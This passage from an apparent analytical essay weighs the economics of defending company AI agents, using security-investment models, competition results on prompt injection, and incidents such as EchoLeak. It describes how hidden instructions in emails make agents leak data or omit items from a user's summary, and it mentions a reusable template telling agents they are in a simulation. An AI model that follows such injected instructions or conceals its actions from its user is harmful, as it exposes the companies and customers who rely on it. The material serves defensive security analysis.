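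The multiplication also assumes that the four chances of detection are independent, which is as doubtful for alarms as for agents. Suppose a company's monitoring catches everything on half the days and nothing on the others, perhaps because one overworked team reads all the alerts. The whole intrusion then goes undetected half the time, just as each step does. Layers of monitoring help most when different people or systems run them.

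Agents can also remove steps from an attack. An outsider who hijacks an agent with access to the customer database may need only two steps where a conventional intruder needs four. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the two-step attack has a 25 percent chance. Requiring a person's approval for large data transfers would restore one of the steps.

### How much to spend

More agents mean more risk, but a company can respond by spending more on security. Gordon and Loeb give the standard model of how much. A company already has some protection and considers adding to it. Someone attacks with a given probability, and L is that probability multiplied by the cost of a breach. The vulnerability v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra, so its expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the vulnerability to S(z, v), which they call the security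 breach probability function. They assume that more spending always lowers S, that each dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and that S approaches zero if spending grows without limit. The net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] L − z.

At the best budget, the last dollar spent on defense removes one dollar of expected loss. The denominator of the cost asymmetry ratio is then 1, so the ratio equals the expected loss added by the attackers' next dollar. The model does not estimate this added loss because it holds the threat fixed.

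Gordon and Loeb study two families of functions, in which α and β measure how productive security spending is:

S = v ÷ (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1).

With the power function v^(αz + 1), very vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect. If α is 0.00001 and L is $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only when v is between roughly 10 and 70 percent. One example is a planned sale of a business unit that many people already know about. Watching all of them would cost more than the secrecy is worth. An agent that reads anyone's email and holds broad permissions might be a similar case, and the company could do better by narrowing the agent's permissions than by paying to guard it.

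For both families, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss vL. With the power function, for a given v, spending reduces the remaining risk at a constant rate k per dollar, so S = v e^(−kz). The best budget as a fraction of the expected loss is then ln(y)/y, where y = kvL. When y is 1 or less, security reduces risk too little to be worth buying. When y is large, a budget that is small relative to the expected loss removes most of the risk. The fraction peaks at y = e, where it equals 1/e.

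More generally, the ceiling holds as long as no dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let u be the share of the original risk that remains at the best budget z. The last dollar reduces the remaining expected loss, uvL, by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/(uvL). Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so ln(1/u) ≥ z/(uvL), or z ≤ vL × u ln(1/u). Since u ln(1/u) is never more than 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

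Defenses that can eliminate a risk break this condition, because the last dollars remove all that remains. Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied to every function that met their assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, shows that it does not. He uses

S = v(1 − z/b)^k,

where spending b dollars brings the risk to zero. The best budget can approach 50 percent of the expected loss within the original assumptions, after a small change to the function's tail. It can approach 100 percent if the function's second derivative may jump. When k is close to 1 the reason is easy to see. If $90,000 removes a $100,000 expected loss, and half the money removes only about half of it, the company should spend nearly the whole $90,000. Disconnecting an agent from a database is a defense of this kind, with the lost automation as its price.

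The ceiling can also fail when a defense has a fixed cost. A monitoring system that costs $50,000 before it catches anything adds 20 percentage points to the budget's share of a $244,000 expected loss. If the fixed cost is high enough, the best choice is to spend nothing. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add a rational attacker who also chooses a budget, and find that the defender should in general spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb's model recommends. The best amount can also jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor rule for a company whose attackers adapt to its defenses.

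### From fifty agents to five hundred

The two formulas can be combined. Let an attack be certain and a breach cost $5 million, so L is $5 million, and let v be the chance of at least one breach among n agents with p at 0.1 percent. Use S = v/(1 + αz) with α = 0.00001 per dollar, a value from Gordon and Loeb's own examples, which means that the first $100,000 halves the risk and $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. The best budget is

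z = (√(αvL) − 1) ÷ α.

| Agents | Chance of a breach with no extra spending | Best budget | Chance of a breach at that budget | Budget plus remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | $0 | 1.0% | $50,000 |
| 50 | 4.9% | $56,000 | 3.1% | $212,000 |
| 500 | 39% | $344,000 | 8.9% | $787,000 |
| 5,000 | 99% | $605,000 | 14% | $1,309,000 |

Extra spending becomes worthwhile only at the 21st agent. Between 50 and 500 agents, the best budget grows about sixfold and the total bill almost fourfold, while the bill per agent falls from about $4,200 to $1,600. Even a company that always spends the best amount faces a higher chance of a breach as it adds agents, because holding that chance at 3.1 percent would cost more than it saves. With this function, the best budget never exceeds 25 percent of the expected loss.

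The bill grows slowly because each dollar protects all the agents at once, as a better filter on a shared mail system might. The company may instead have to secure each agent separately, by reviewing its permissions and connections. If $2,000 spent on an agent halves that agent's risk, the result at 50 agents is nearly the same as before. At 500 agents, however, the total bill is about $1.9 million, nine times what it was at 50, and the chance of a breach is 32 percent. The cost of defending many agents therefore depends heavily on how much of their security a company can buy centrally. But central defenses are the most likely to fail for every agent together, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they did not model a single investment that protects several sets of information with correlated risks.

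*The Security Cost of Intelligence* models the probability of a breach through AI systems as a/(a + d), where a is the extent of deployment and d is defensive spending, and assumes that the damage from a breach is proportional to a. The company's best response is to raise d in proportion to a, so the probability stays the same and the total cost grows in proportion to deployment. The probability rose in the table because the loss was fixed at $5 million, whereas in this model each added agent also increases the potential loss and so justifies more defense.

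The breach probability does not stay constant if openings grow faster than deployment, for instance because new agents connect to all the old ones. If the number of openings grows with the square of deployment, ten times as much deployment multiplies the best achievable breach probability by about 3.2, as long as the result stays below 100 percent.

### Waiting to be attacked

All these budgets assume that the company knows how risky each entry point is. A company that has just connected fifty agents may have little idea whether the weakest one is the email assistant, the scheduling tool or something nobody has thought about. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, show that such a company may be better off leaving known weaknesses unfixed until someone attacks.

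In the model, a defender protects an asset worth $1 million against 25 possible attacks and can block each one by paying for the matching defense. The defender knows what defenses cost but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. In every round, the attacker, who knows the true costs, uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The attacker's expected cost is $15,000 for the cheapest attack and rises by $1,000 for each one after it.

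| Level of uncertainty about attack costs | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses bought if there is only one chance to buy | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Defenses bought at the start if more can follow | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack if more can follow | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending if more can follow | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the 11 cheapest attacks. It leaves the twelfth unblocked because that attack would cost $26,000, and the attacker would gain only $25,000 if its gain equals the defender's loss. At moderate uncertainty, a defender with only one chance to buy adds a twelfth defense to be safe. At high uncertainty, that defender buys nothing because too much of the money would go to the wrong defenses, and the attacker then attacks in every round.

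In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who can add defenses later buys fewer at the start and waits for attacks to reveal the weak points. At an uncertainty level of 1, waiting raises the share of rounds with an attack from 2.4 to 6.1 percent, but also raises the return on security spending from 31 to 53 percent. A breach therefore doesn't prove that a company was negligent. But the model includes only the defender's own losses, and customers whose data the attacker steals in one of those attacks might prefer that the company had not waited.

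They compare the pattern to British payment cards. Banks replaced signatures with PINs in shops and began checking the chips in cards at shops and cash machines. Thieves then moved to foreign cash machines without the new checks and to purchases that didn't need the physical card. The banks had foreseen that fraud with lost and stolen cards would fall at home, but not how quickly thieves would adapt. Many then issued card readers that checked PINs for online transactions.

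Waiting for an attack to reveal a weakness makes sense only if the company can survive the attack. It can survive losing $25,000 on a $1 million asset, but it may not survive an attack through a flaw in a connector shared by 500 agents. The company must also be able to find the weakness afterward, which it may not be able to do if the logs record a hijacked agent's theft as ordinary work. Finally, it has to fix the weakness before the attacker returns. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender gets a turn between attacks, but an automated attacker could exploit one agent and move on to the next within minutes.

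### Testing instead of waiting

A company can also learn where it is weak by having testers or testing software attack each entry point and record what works. In Böhme and Moore's figures, cutting uncertainty from 4 to 1 raises the number of defenses worth buying in advance from seven to nine and lowers the share of rounds with an attack from 15.7 to 6.1 percent. At $25,000 per attack, that saves about $2,400 a round, before paying for the tests and the two extra defenses. At zero uncertainty, the defender has no reason to wait and buys all 11 defenses at the start.

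AI makes this option cheaper because a company can test its own systems with the same kind of agent that criminals use to probe thousands of targets. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated model to the work software makers do before release, on the premise that careful engineering reduces the defender's uncertainty and raises the attacker's costs. A retailer could likewise test a new refund agent with hostile emails before letting it handle customers' money.

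Testing is unlikely to eliminate the uncertainty, however. A test shows how hard a system is to breach with the tester's tools, and attackers may have different ones. Results also go out of date when the company adds an agent, changes a connection or moves to a new model. Even if the company knew every weakness, it would still have to fix them. Bono argues that automated self-attack can shrink the attackers' advantage but not remove it, because a defender has to turn each discovery into a change that keeps systems running and compatible with one another.

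The speed of repair matters more as attackers get faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) describes a campaign that year against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. An attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and run exploits, got the first one working on a real target in under four hours, and compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. For most victims, an attack on their own systems came too late to serve as a warning. Another company's breach could have warned them, but only if they could act on it within hours.

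In the mathematical model that accompanies this example, each flaw attracts a growing number of attackers until someone patches it. The expected total number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and effective patching. Testing speeds up only discovery, so a company that finds flaws faster than it can patch them remains exposed. If the weak point is an agent's access, withdrawing a permission can be much faster than waiting for a patch, provided the company can do without the work that required it.

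## Agents as a way into company systems

Premise 1 is that each agent adds a way in or widens what an intruder can reach. An agent can do one without the other. A chatbot that reads strangers' messages but has no access to anything gives an intruder a way in, but nothing further to reach. An agent that reads only internal files but has broad permissions widens what an intruder can reach after getting in some other way.

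### How a message becomes an action

An ordinary program might read suppliers' invoices and enter the amounts in the accounts. If an invoice contains "pay this twice", the program stores the words as text or rejects the file. An agent passes the same words to a language model, which, as David C explained, receives commands and data as one stream. The model usually ignores the instruction but occasionally follows it. Different training can make this rarer, but no patch can eliminate it the way a patch can fix an ordinary software flaw.

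The accounting system then accepts the agent's request like any other because the request carries a valid token. The agent's access is often permanent, whereas an employee logs in and out.

Agents also work across applications. The invoice program can at worst corrupt the accounts, but if an agent can search files and send mail, an outsider's message can get it to find company data and send it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model warns that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed. It adds that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

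The victim may not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check for urgent email. A marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The agent's log records what it did, but such logs are usually too long for anyone to check.

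### Two public competitions

The best public measurements come from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security, with the UK AI Security Institute and the model developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4 percent) succeeded. The success rate per session, which could include many attempts, averaged 5.7 percent when participants addressed the agent directly and 27.1 percent when they hid instructions in material it read.

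The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, and with ten attacks most models failed in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked against some target, so the figures show what happens once effective attacks circulate.

The second competition, in late 2025, covered only hidden instructions and set a stricter test. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user a final answer that did not reveal it. Dziemian and colleagues count 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using business tools, like the retailer's (4.8 percent), than against agents writing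 code (2.5 percent). At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real outsider would have to guess much of this. But participants could plant only one message and could not follow it up. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. The rates are not evidence of improvement since the spring, because the two competitions used different scenarios and defined success differently.

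The effort needed to reuse an attack may matter more than the average success rate. Against Claude Opus 4.5, participants needed about 200 attempts per success. But when the organizers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again for the Claude and GPT families. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on every other model. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. Once attackers find an attack that works, they can repeat it with much less effort, at least until the developer learns of it. Using agents from several suppliers therefore protects a company less than it might expect.

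### From one try to a hundred

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. This is the formula used earlier for many agents, applied here to many attempts.

Newer measurements allow a check on the assumption that tries are independent. For Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they had worked on several models. The table compares the measured chance of at least one success with the chance expected if tries were independent.

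| | 1 try | 10 tries, measured | 10 tries, if independent | 15 tries, measured | 15 tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if the attempts were independent, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. (The one-try figures are rounded, so the comparison is rough, especially for Fable 5.1.) Suppose half of a company's agents fall to 2 percent of attempts and the other half never do. The average is still 1 percent, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one agent chosen at random succeeds 43 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent if every agent fell to 1 percent of attempts. An attacker who sends one message to each of 10,000 companies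 can expect 100 successes at an average rate of 1 percent, whether or not the agents differ.

The choice of model makes a large difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, failed 9.2 percent of the time within 15 tries, and most of the others failed between 24 and 53 percent of the time. Anthropic published these figures on its own and its competitors' models, though Gray Swan did the testing. Cheaper models, which companies are likely to choose for repetitive work, are also gaining some of this protection. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5.

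### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of old attacks is an easy test. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models score too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to tell them apart. Dziemian and colleagues point to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which attackers who adapted to each defense got past several that had earlier been reported to stop every attack tried.

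Anthropic's card includes a harder test of this kind. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It later trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks. The filter in the table is software that checks incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

| | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios with a success, no filter | Scenarios with a success, with filter |
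|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attacker, Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Earlier attacker, Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Claude Fable 5.1 thus has a failure rate of 0.1 percent or 57 percent, depending on the attacker and its preparation, so no single number describes how easy an agent is to fool. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a stress test because it practiced on the same scenarios used to grade it. Real attackers seldom know their target's setup so well, and each failed attempt may give them away. But a criminal could buy a copy of a widely sold product and rehearse against it.

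The filter stopped most attempts, but it protected few scenarios from an attacker who kept trying. It helped more where failures were rarer. If Claude Opus 5's 0.4 percent failure rate had applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts would have broken about 22 of them, but the earlier attacker broke only 11. The rest withstood all 200 attempts, which suggests that a company can gain a lot by finding out which of its agents' tasks are vulnerable.

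One result shows how defenses can interfere with each other. Claude Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard against helping hackers, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model answered 95 percent of the requests in the test with the earlier attacker and about 64 percent in the test with the stronger one, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. This is limited evidence that Fable 5.1 itself resists attacks better, because the attacks that did not trigger the safeguard may also have been weaker.

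Adding a check on the agent's actions gave better results. In a test of agents that use a web browser, 2.6 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards. None of 1,100 attempts succeeded with both the filter and a second program that blocks dangerous actions. Even if those attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The attacks were also written against an older model and did not adapt to the new defenses.

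Other figures from developers show the same weakness to instructions in outside material. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but 97.13 percent of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in an earlier OpenAI model. Progress is also uneven. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than its predecessor on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that it got worse at resisting instructions in text that employees paste in themselves.

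Nearly all these tests use simulated companies. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty, paid for by several developers, for attacks on agent software already in commercial use. The bounty should give a better idea of what a customer faces.

### Was the agent fooled?

Laboratory rates show that the way in exists. Actual incidents can show whether intruders need it.

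The clearest case of a fooled agent is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Aim showed that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the search added the email to the model's input alongside internal documents. The instructions made the model put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, sending the details to the outsider.

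In EchoLeak, the agent was the way in, and its access to the employee's files determined what an outsider could take. But the data left through an ordinary weakness in how the page loaded images, and fixing that weakness would have stopped the theft even if the model could still be tricked. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack was possible in a very widely used product, but it does not count as a known loss.

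The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 did cause losses. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held access tokens for those companies' Salesforce databases so that it could record the conversations there. Google's investigators found that intruders had got into Salesloft's code repository between March and June, moved from there to Drift's cloud systems and stolen the tokens. Over about ten days in August, the intruders used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce databases and searched the copies for passwords and keys to other systems. Google said more than 700 companies may have been affected. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, found 104 of its access tokens in the stolen records and replaced them.

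The intruders used the agent's stolen tokens without needing to fool the agent or talk to it, so a calendar tool or a billing program with the same tokens would have served them just as well. The thefts still support the second part of premise 1, because hundreds of companies had given Drift access to customer records so that it could do its job. They also show that a company can block such an attack without making the agent less useful. The intruders tried a stolen token at Okta, which sells login software, and failed because Okta accepted the token only from listed network addresses.

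In the 2026 reports, agents appear mostly on the intruder's side. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case that Spain's data protection agency is investigating, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a software flaw and used it to reach personal data. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Both cases bear on how cheap and fast attacks have become, but neither shows an intruder getting in by fooling an agent that the victim had installed.

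Prompt injection has high success rates in demanding tests but has played a small part in the best-known thefts. Intruders may have easier ways in, such as stolen tokens, and may turn to injection when those run out. Or injection may happen more often than anyone reports, since a successful attack can leave a normal-looking answer and a log of authorized actions. We can't tell from the incidents which explanation is right. If the second is right, a count of known cases would be too low.

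### How many agents, and how many accounts

Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 88 percent of organizations used AI in at least one business function. In the same survey, 62 percent were at least experimenting with agents, but only 23 percent were expanding their use of agents in some part of the business. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has some interest in reporting high figures, though it has no interest in selling security. The survey is a year old, and adoption has probably grown since.

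Assessing premise 1 requires knowing how many agents both read text from outsiders and can take damaging actions. A survey answer about "agents" could refer to a refund system with access to payments or a pilot project that drafts meeting notes.

The figures for non-human identities are worse. The ratios people usually quote come from companies that sell tools for managing these accounts. For every human identity in 2025, CyberArk counted about 80 machine identities and Entro Security counted 144 non-human ones. At a company with 1,000 employees, the gap is more than 60,000 accounts, so the two are probably counting different things. Neither ratio shows how many of the accounts belong to agents. Most belong to ordinary software and existed before anyone installed an agent, so agents have added to an old problem of forgotten keys and excessive access.

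### What an agent replaces

Counting agents only as new ways into a company also ignores the people they replace. The retailer's email once went to clerks, who could be tricked too. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,000 employees of a hospital system over eight months. About 10 percent clicked on a bad link in the first month, and by the end more than half had clicked at least once. Training made almost no difference. A click is not a completed theft, so these rates can't be compared directly with the injection rates, but people, like agents, are more likely to fail at least once as the number of attempts grows.

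If a company gives an agent a token that covers one customer's order and expires within minutes, the agent can be safer than a clerk with a password to the whole order database, or an old script whose password nobody has changed in years. Agents compare less favorably when a trick spreads, because copies of the same agent will often make the same mistake at about the same time, while clerks make separate mistakes and one of them may warn the others.

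### Limits on agents and their price

Designers can limit the damage from prompt injection without making the model harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training models to resist injection won't be enough, and they recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted material from influencing its decisions.

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model reads only the user's request and writes a fixed plan as a short program. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the untrusted material and returns pieces of information, such as an address or a date. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that would send it somewhere the rules don't allow. Hidden text can still corrupt a piece of information, but it can't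 add a step to the plan.

On a standard set of office tasks, this system completed 77 percent with its security guarantee, while an unprotected agent completed 84 percent. The difference is modest on average, but it falls on particular kinds of work. An agent with a fixed plan can't handle "do whatever the client asks in this email", because the steps depend on the untrusted text. Companies want agents in large part for such open-ended requests. Someone must also write the system's rules and keep them up to date.

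Narrow permissions have a similar drawback for the retailer. If its agent can look up only the sender's own order, it can't help a customer who writes from a new address or asks about a gift someone else bought. A person has to handle those messages. If they make up 5 percent of the mail, the retailer keeps most of its savings and removes the risk that one message exposes everyone's records.

Human approval is the most flexible limit, but it can easily take the most staff time. If the agent receives 200 refund requests a day and a careful check takes two minutes, checking them all takes nearly seven hours, most of a clerk's working day. If only the 20 requests above $100 need approval, the work falls to 40 minutes, but the 180 smaller refunds go out unchecked. The clerk also has to look at the order itself, because an agent that has been fooled may give a convincing explanation for the refund.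 An outsider who fools the agent can then get at most $100 per unapproved refund, and a daily limit on unapproved refunds caps the loss if the trick works many times.

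## When an attack pays

A cap on refunds also makes the retailer a less attractive target, because criminals want an attack to bring in more than it costs. According to Premise 3, AI makes attempts so cheap that many more targets become profitable to attack.

### The break-even value

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it ends with money in the attacker's hands, and G the gain when it does. The expected profit per attempt is

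pG − c.

The break-even value is the smallest gain from a successful attack that covers the average cost of the attempts needed to achieve it. Setting the expected profit to zero gives

break-even value = c/p.

Suppose a skilled person's attack costs $20,000 in time and tools and works one time in ten. The attacker needs ten attempts per success on average, so a target must be worth at least $200,000 for the attacker to break even. An automated attack that costs $200 and works one time in fifty breaks even at $10,000. It is a fifth as likely to work but costs a hundredth as much, so the break-even value falls by a factor of 20.

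The number of companies that become worth attacking depends on how much each company is worth to an attacker. Suppose the number worth at least G is proportional to 1/G. If 1,000 companies are worth $200,000 or more, then 20,000 are worth $10,000 or more. Over half of the 19,000 new targets are worth less than $20,000, so a small increase in the attacker's costs can make attacking many of them unprofitable again.

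Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that the cost of an attack must include finding a suitable victim and turning access into money. He thinks these costs are the main limit on attackers. If attacks cost nothing, he says, criminals would attack everyone continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic.

### Why most weak points go unattacked

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why everyone isn't hacked every day. They cite a survey in which 90 percent of people reused passwords across accounts and 20 percent had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet fewer than 5 percent of users were estimated at the time to have an account hijacked each year. If attackers exploited everyone's weakest point, far more people would have been victims.

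Their answer is that a criminal who attacks a crowd also pays for the failures. Suppose an attacker tries one method on N people. The expected profit is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N),

where p_i is the chance that the method works on person i, G_i is what that person is worth, s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the theft afterward, and C(N) is the cost of trying everyone. If most people resist the method, the attack can lose money even though it would work perfectly on a few. The attacker therefore faces something close to total-effort defense, and careless people free ride on careful ones. In the weakest-target game the least protected party gets hit, but here even that party escapes if there are too few like it.

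One of their examples is a customer with $100 in a bank account who uses their dog's name as the password. Suppose 1 percent of customers do this, and a script can find the dog's name for 1 percent of people and the bank username for 1 percent. If the three are independent, the attacker gets into one account in a million. If 100 criminals try this, they all reach the same accounts and have to share the money, so each makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked. People who make one of these mistakes probably make the others too, but even if the same 1 percent of customers made all three, the average would be only a cent.

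So the premise about the least defended point can be right about what would happen to a company under attack and still overstate the danger, because most weak points never attract an attack. Being one of many possible victims no longer protects someone whom an attacker has singled out. That attacker looks for the victim's weakest link, the method with the best chance of success for its cost. Florêncio and Herley also limit their model to consumers attacked by strangers who want money. A company has more to steal than the average consumer, and its size and business are usually public, so it can expect less protection from being one of many.

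### Tailoring an attack to each victim

A criminal who wants to exploit each victim's own weakness normally has to spend time on each victim. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) calls an attack scalable if attacking twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. Spam is scalable, but an attack that takes an hour's work per victim is not. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of only 386 victims.

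A better success rate doesn't make up for the targeted attacker's smaller reach. In one experiment, generic phishing messages fooled 16 percent of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72 percent. Personalization raised the success rate 4.5-fold, but targeting reduces reach 900,000-fold. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average and has to be able to recognize them. Such victims are rare where value is concentrated. Herley points out that fewer than 2 percent of Americans have above-average wealth.

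An agent can personalize a message without an hour of human work. If this cost a cent per message, it would still be far too expensive for the spam campaign, where a 4.5-fold improvement would bring in less than three thousandths of a cent more per email. But if the same improvement raises the chance of stealing $10,000 from a company from 1 in 10,000 to 4.5 in 10,000, it adds $3.50 to the expected return on each message. As personalization gets cheaper, it therefore becomes profitable against companies well before it does against the average consumer.

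The attacker also has to choose targets. In Herley's analysis, a target is viable if the attack would work on it and bring in more than it cost. Suppose one target in 10,000 is viable, and the attacker needs one in 20 of the targets they attack to be viable. The attacker must find some visible feature, such as a line of business or a postal code, that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. According to figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram, a test with decades of research behind it, is only about 14 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for one without.

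Cheaper attempts relax this requirement. The table assumes that a success brings in $10,000 and that one target in 10,000 is viable.

| Cost of one attempt | Share of attempts that must succeed | How much more common the feature must be among viable targets |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 20 | about 500 times |
| $50 | 1 in 200 | about 50 times |
| $5 | 1 in 2,000 | about 5 times |
| $1 | 1 in 10,000 | no difference needed |

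At a dollar per attempt, the attacker can choose targets at random and break even. Tailored attacks would then be cheap enough to try on anyone, and being one of many potential targets would no longer protect the careless. Agents could also help attackers choose targets by reading companies' websites and job advertisements for clues about their software. Herley suggests creating fake targets as a countermeasure. If decoys cut the share of viable targets to one in 20,000, random attacks at a dollar each would lose money again.

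### Small and unusual targets

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models will let criminals attack many victims and tailor the attack to each, where previously they had to choose between the two. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing an exploit. This cost is lower for an obscure program than for a popular one, but it doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs more than a thousandth as much as an exploit for one with 10 million.

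If an attacker earns $2 from each user, attacking a program with 10 million users yields $20 million, so an exploit that costs $500,000 is very profitable. A program with 10,000 users yields $20,000, so an exploit that costs $50,000 loses money. If a model can find the flaw and write the exploit for $2,000, attacking the smaller program makes a profit of $18,000.

The agents that companies set up for themselves are an extreme case of obscure software. The retailer's refund agent, with its particular connectors and permissions, may be the only one like it. Few criminals would have bothered to study it when that took an expert days. A company that relied on its setup being unusual loses that protection once an attacker can use another agent to study it, although the attacker still can't buy a copy to practice on.

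Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model's errors do little to limit this kind of crime. If one otherwise successful attempt in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, p falls by 10 percent and the break-even value rises by 11 percent.

Carlini and colleagues tested one part of the argument on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70 percent of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct. The model could also answer questions that no ordinary scanner can, and it identified an executive who was having an affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the model $60 to $100, so the model was worth using only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. The price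 has been falling quickly. The researchers note that a small model available in 2025 was more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of its price.

The experiment begins after the break-in and stops before anyone asks the executive for money. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The experiment is good evidence that searching a victim's files has become cheap, but it doesn't show how much a blackmailer would earn.

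*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* extends the argument to neglected components, such as embedded devices, that give access to something more valuable. For such a target, G includes whatever the intruder can reach from it. The paper doesn't estimate the cost of an attack, but it surveys tests from early 2026, including one of attack generation in which the best system succeeded 12.5 percent of the time. Even at that rate, an attacker breaks even if G is only eight times the cost of an attempt.

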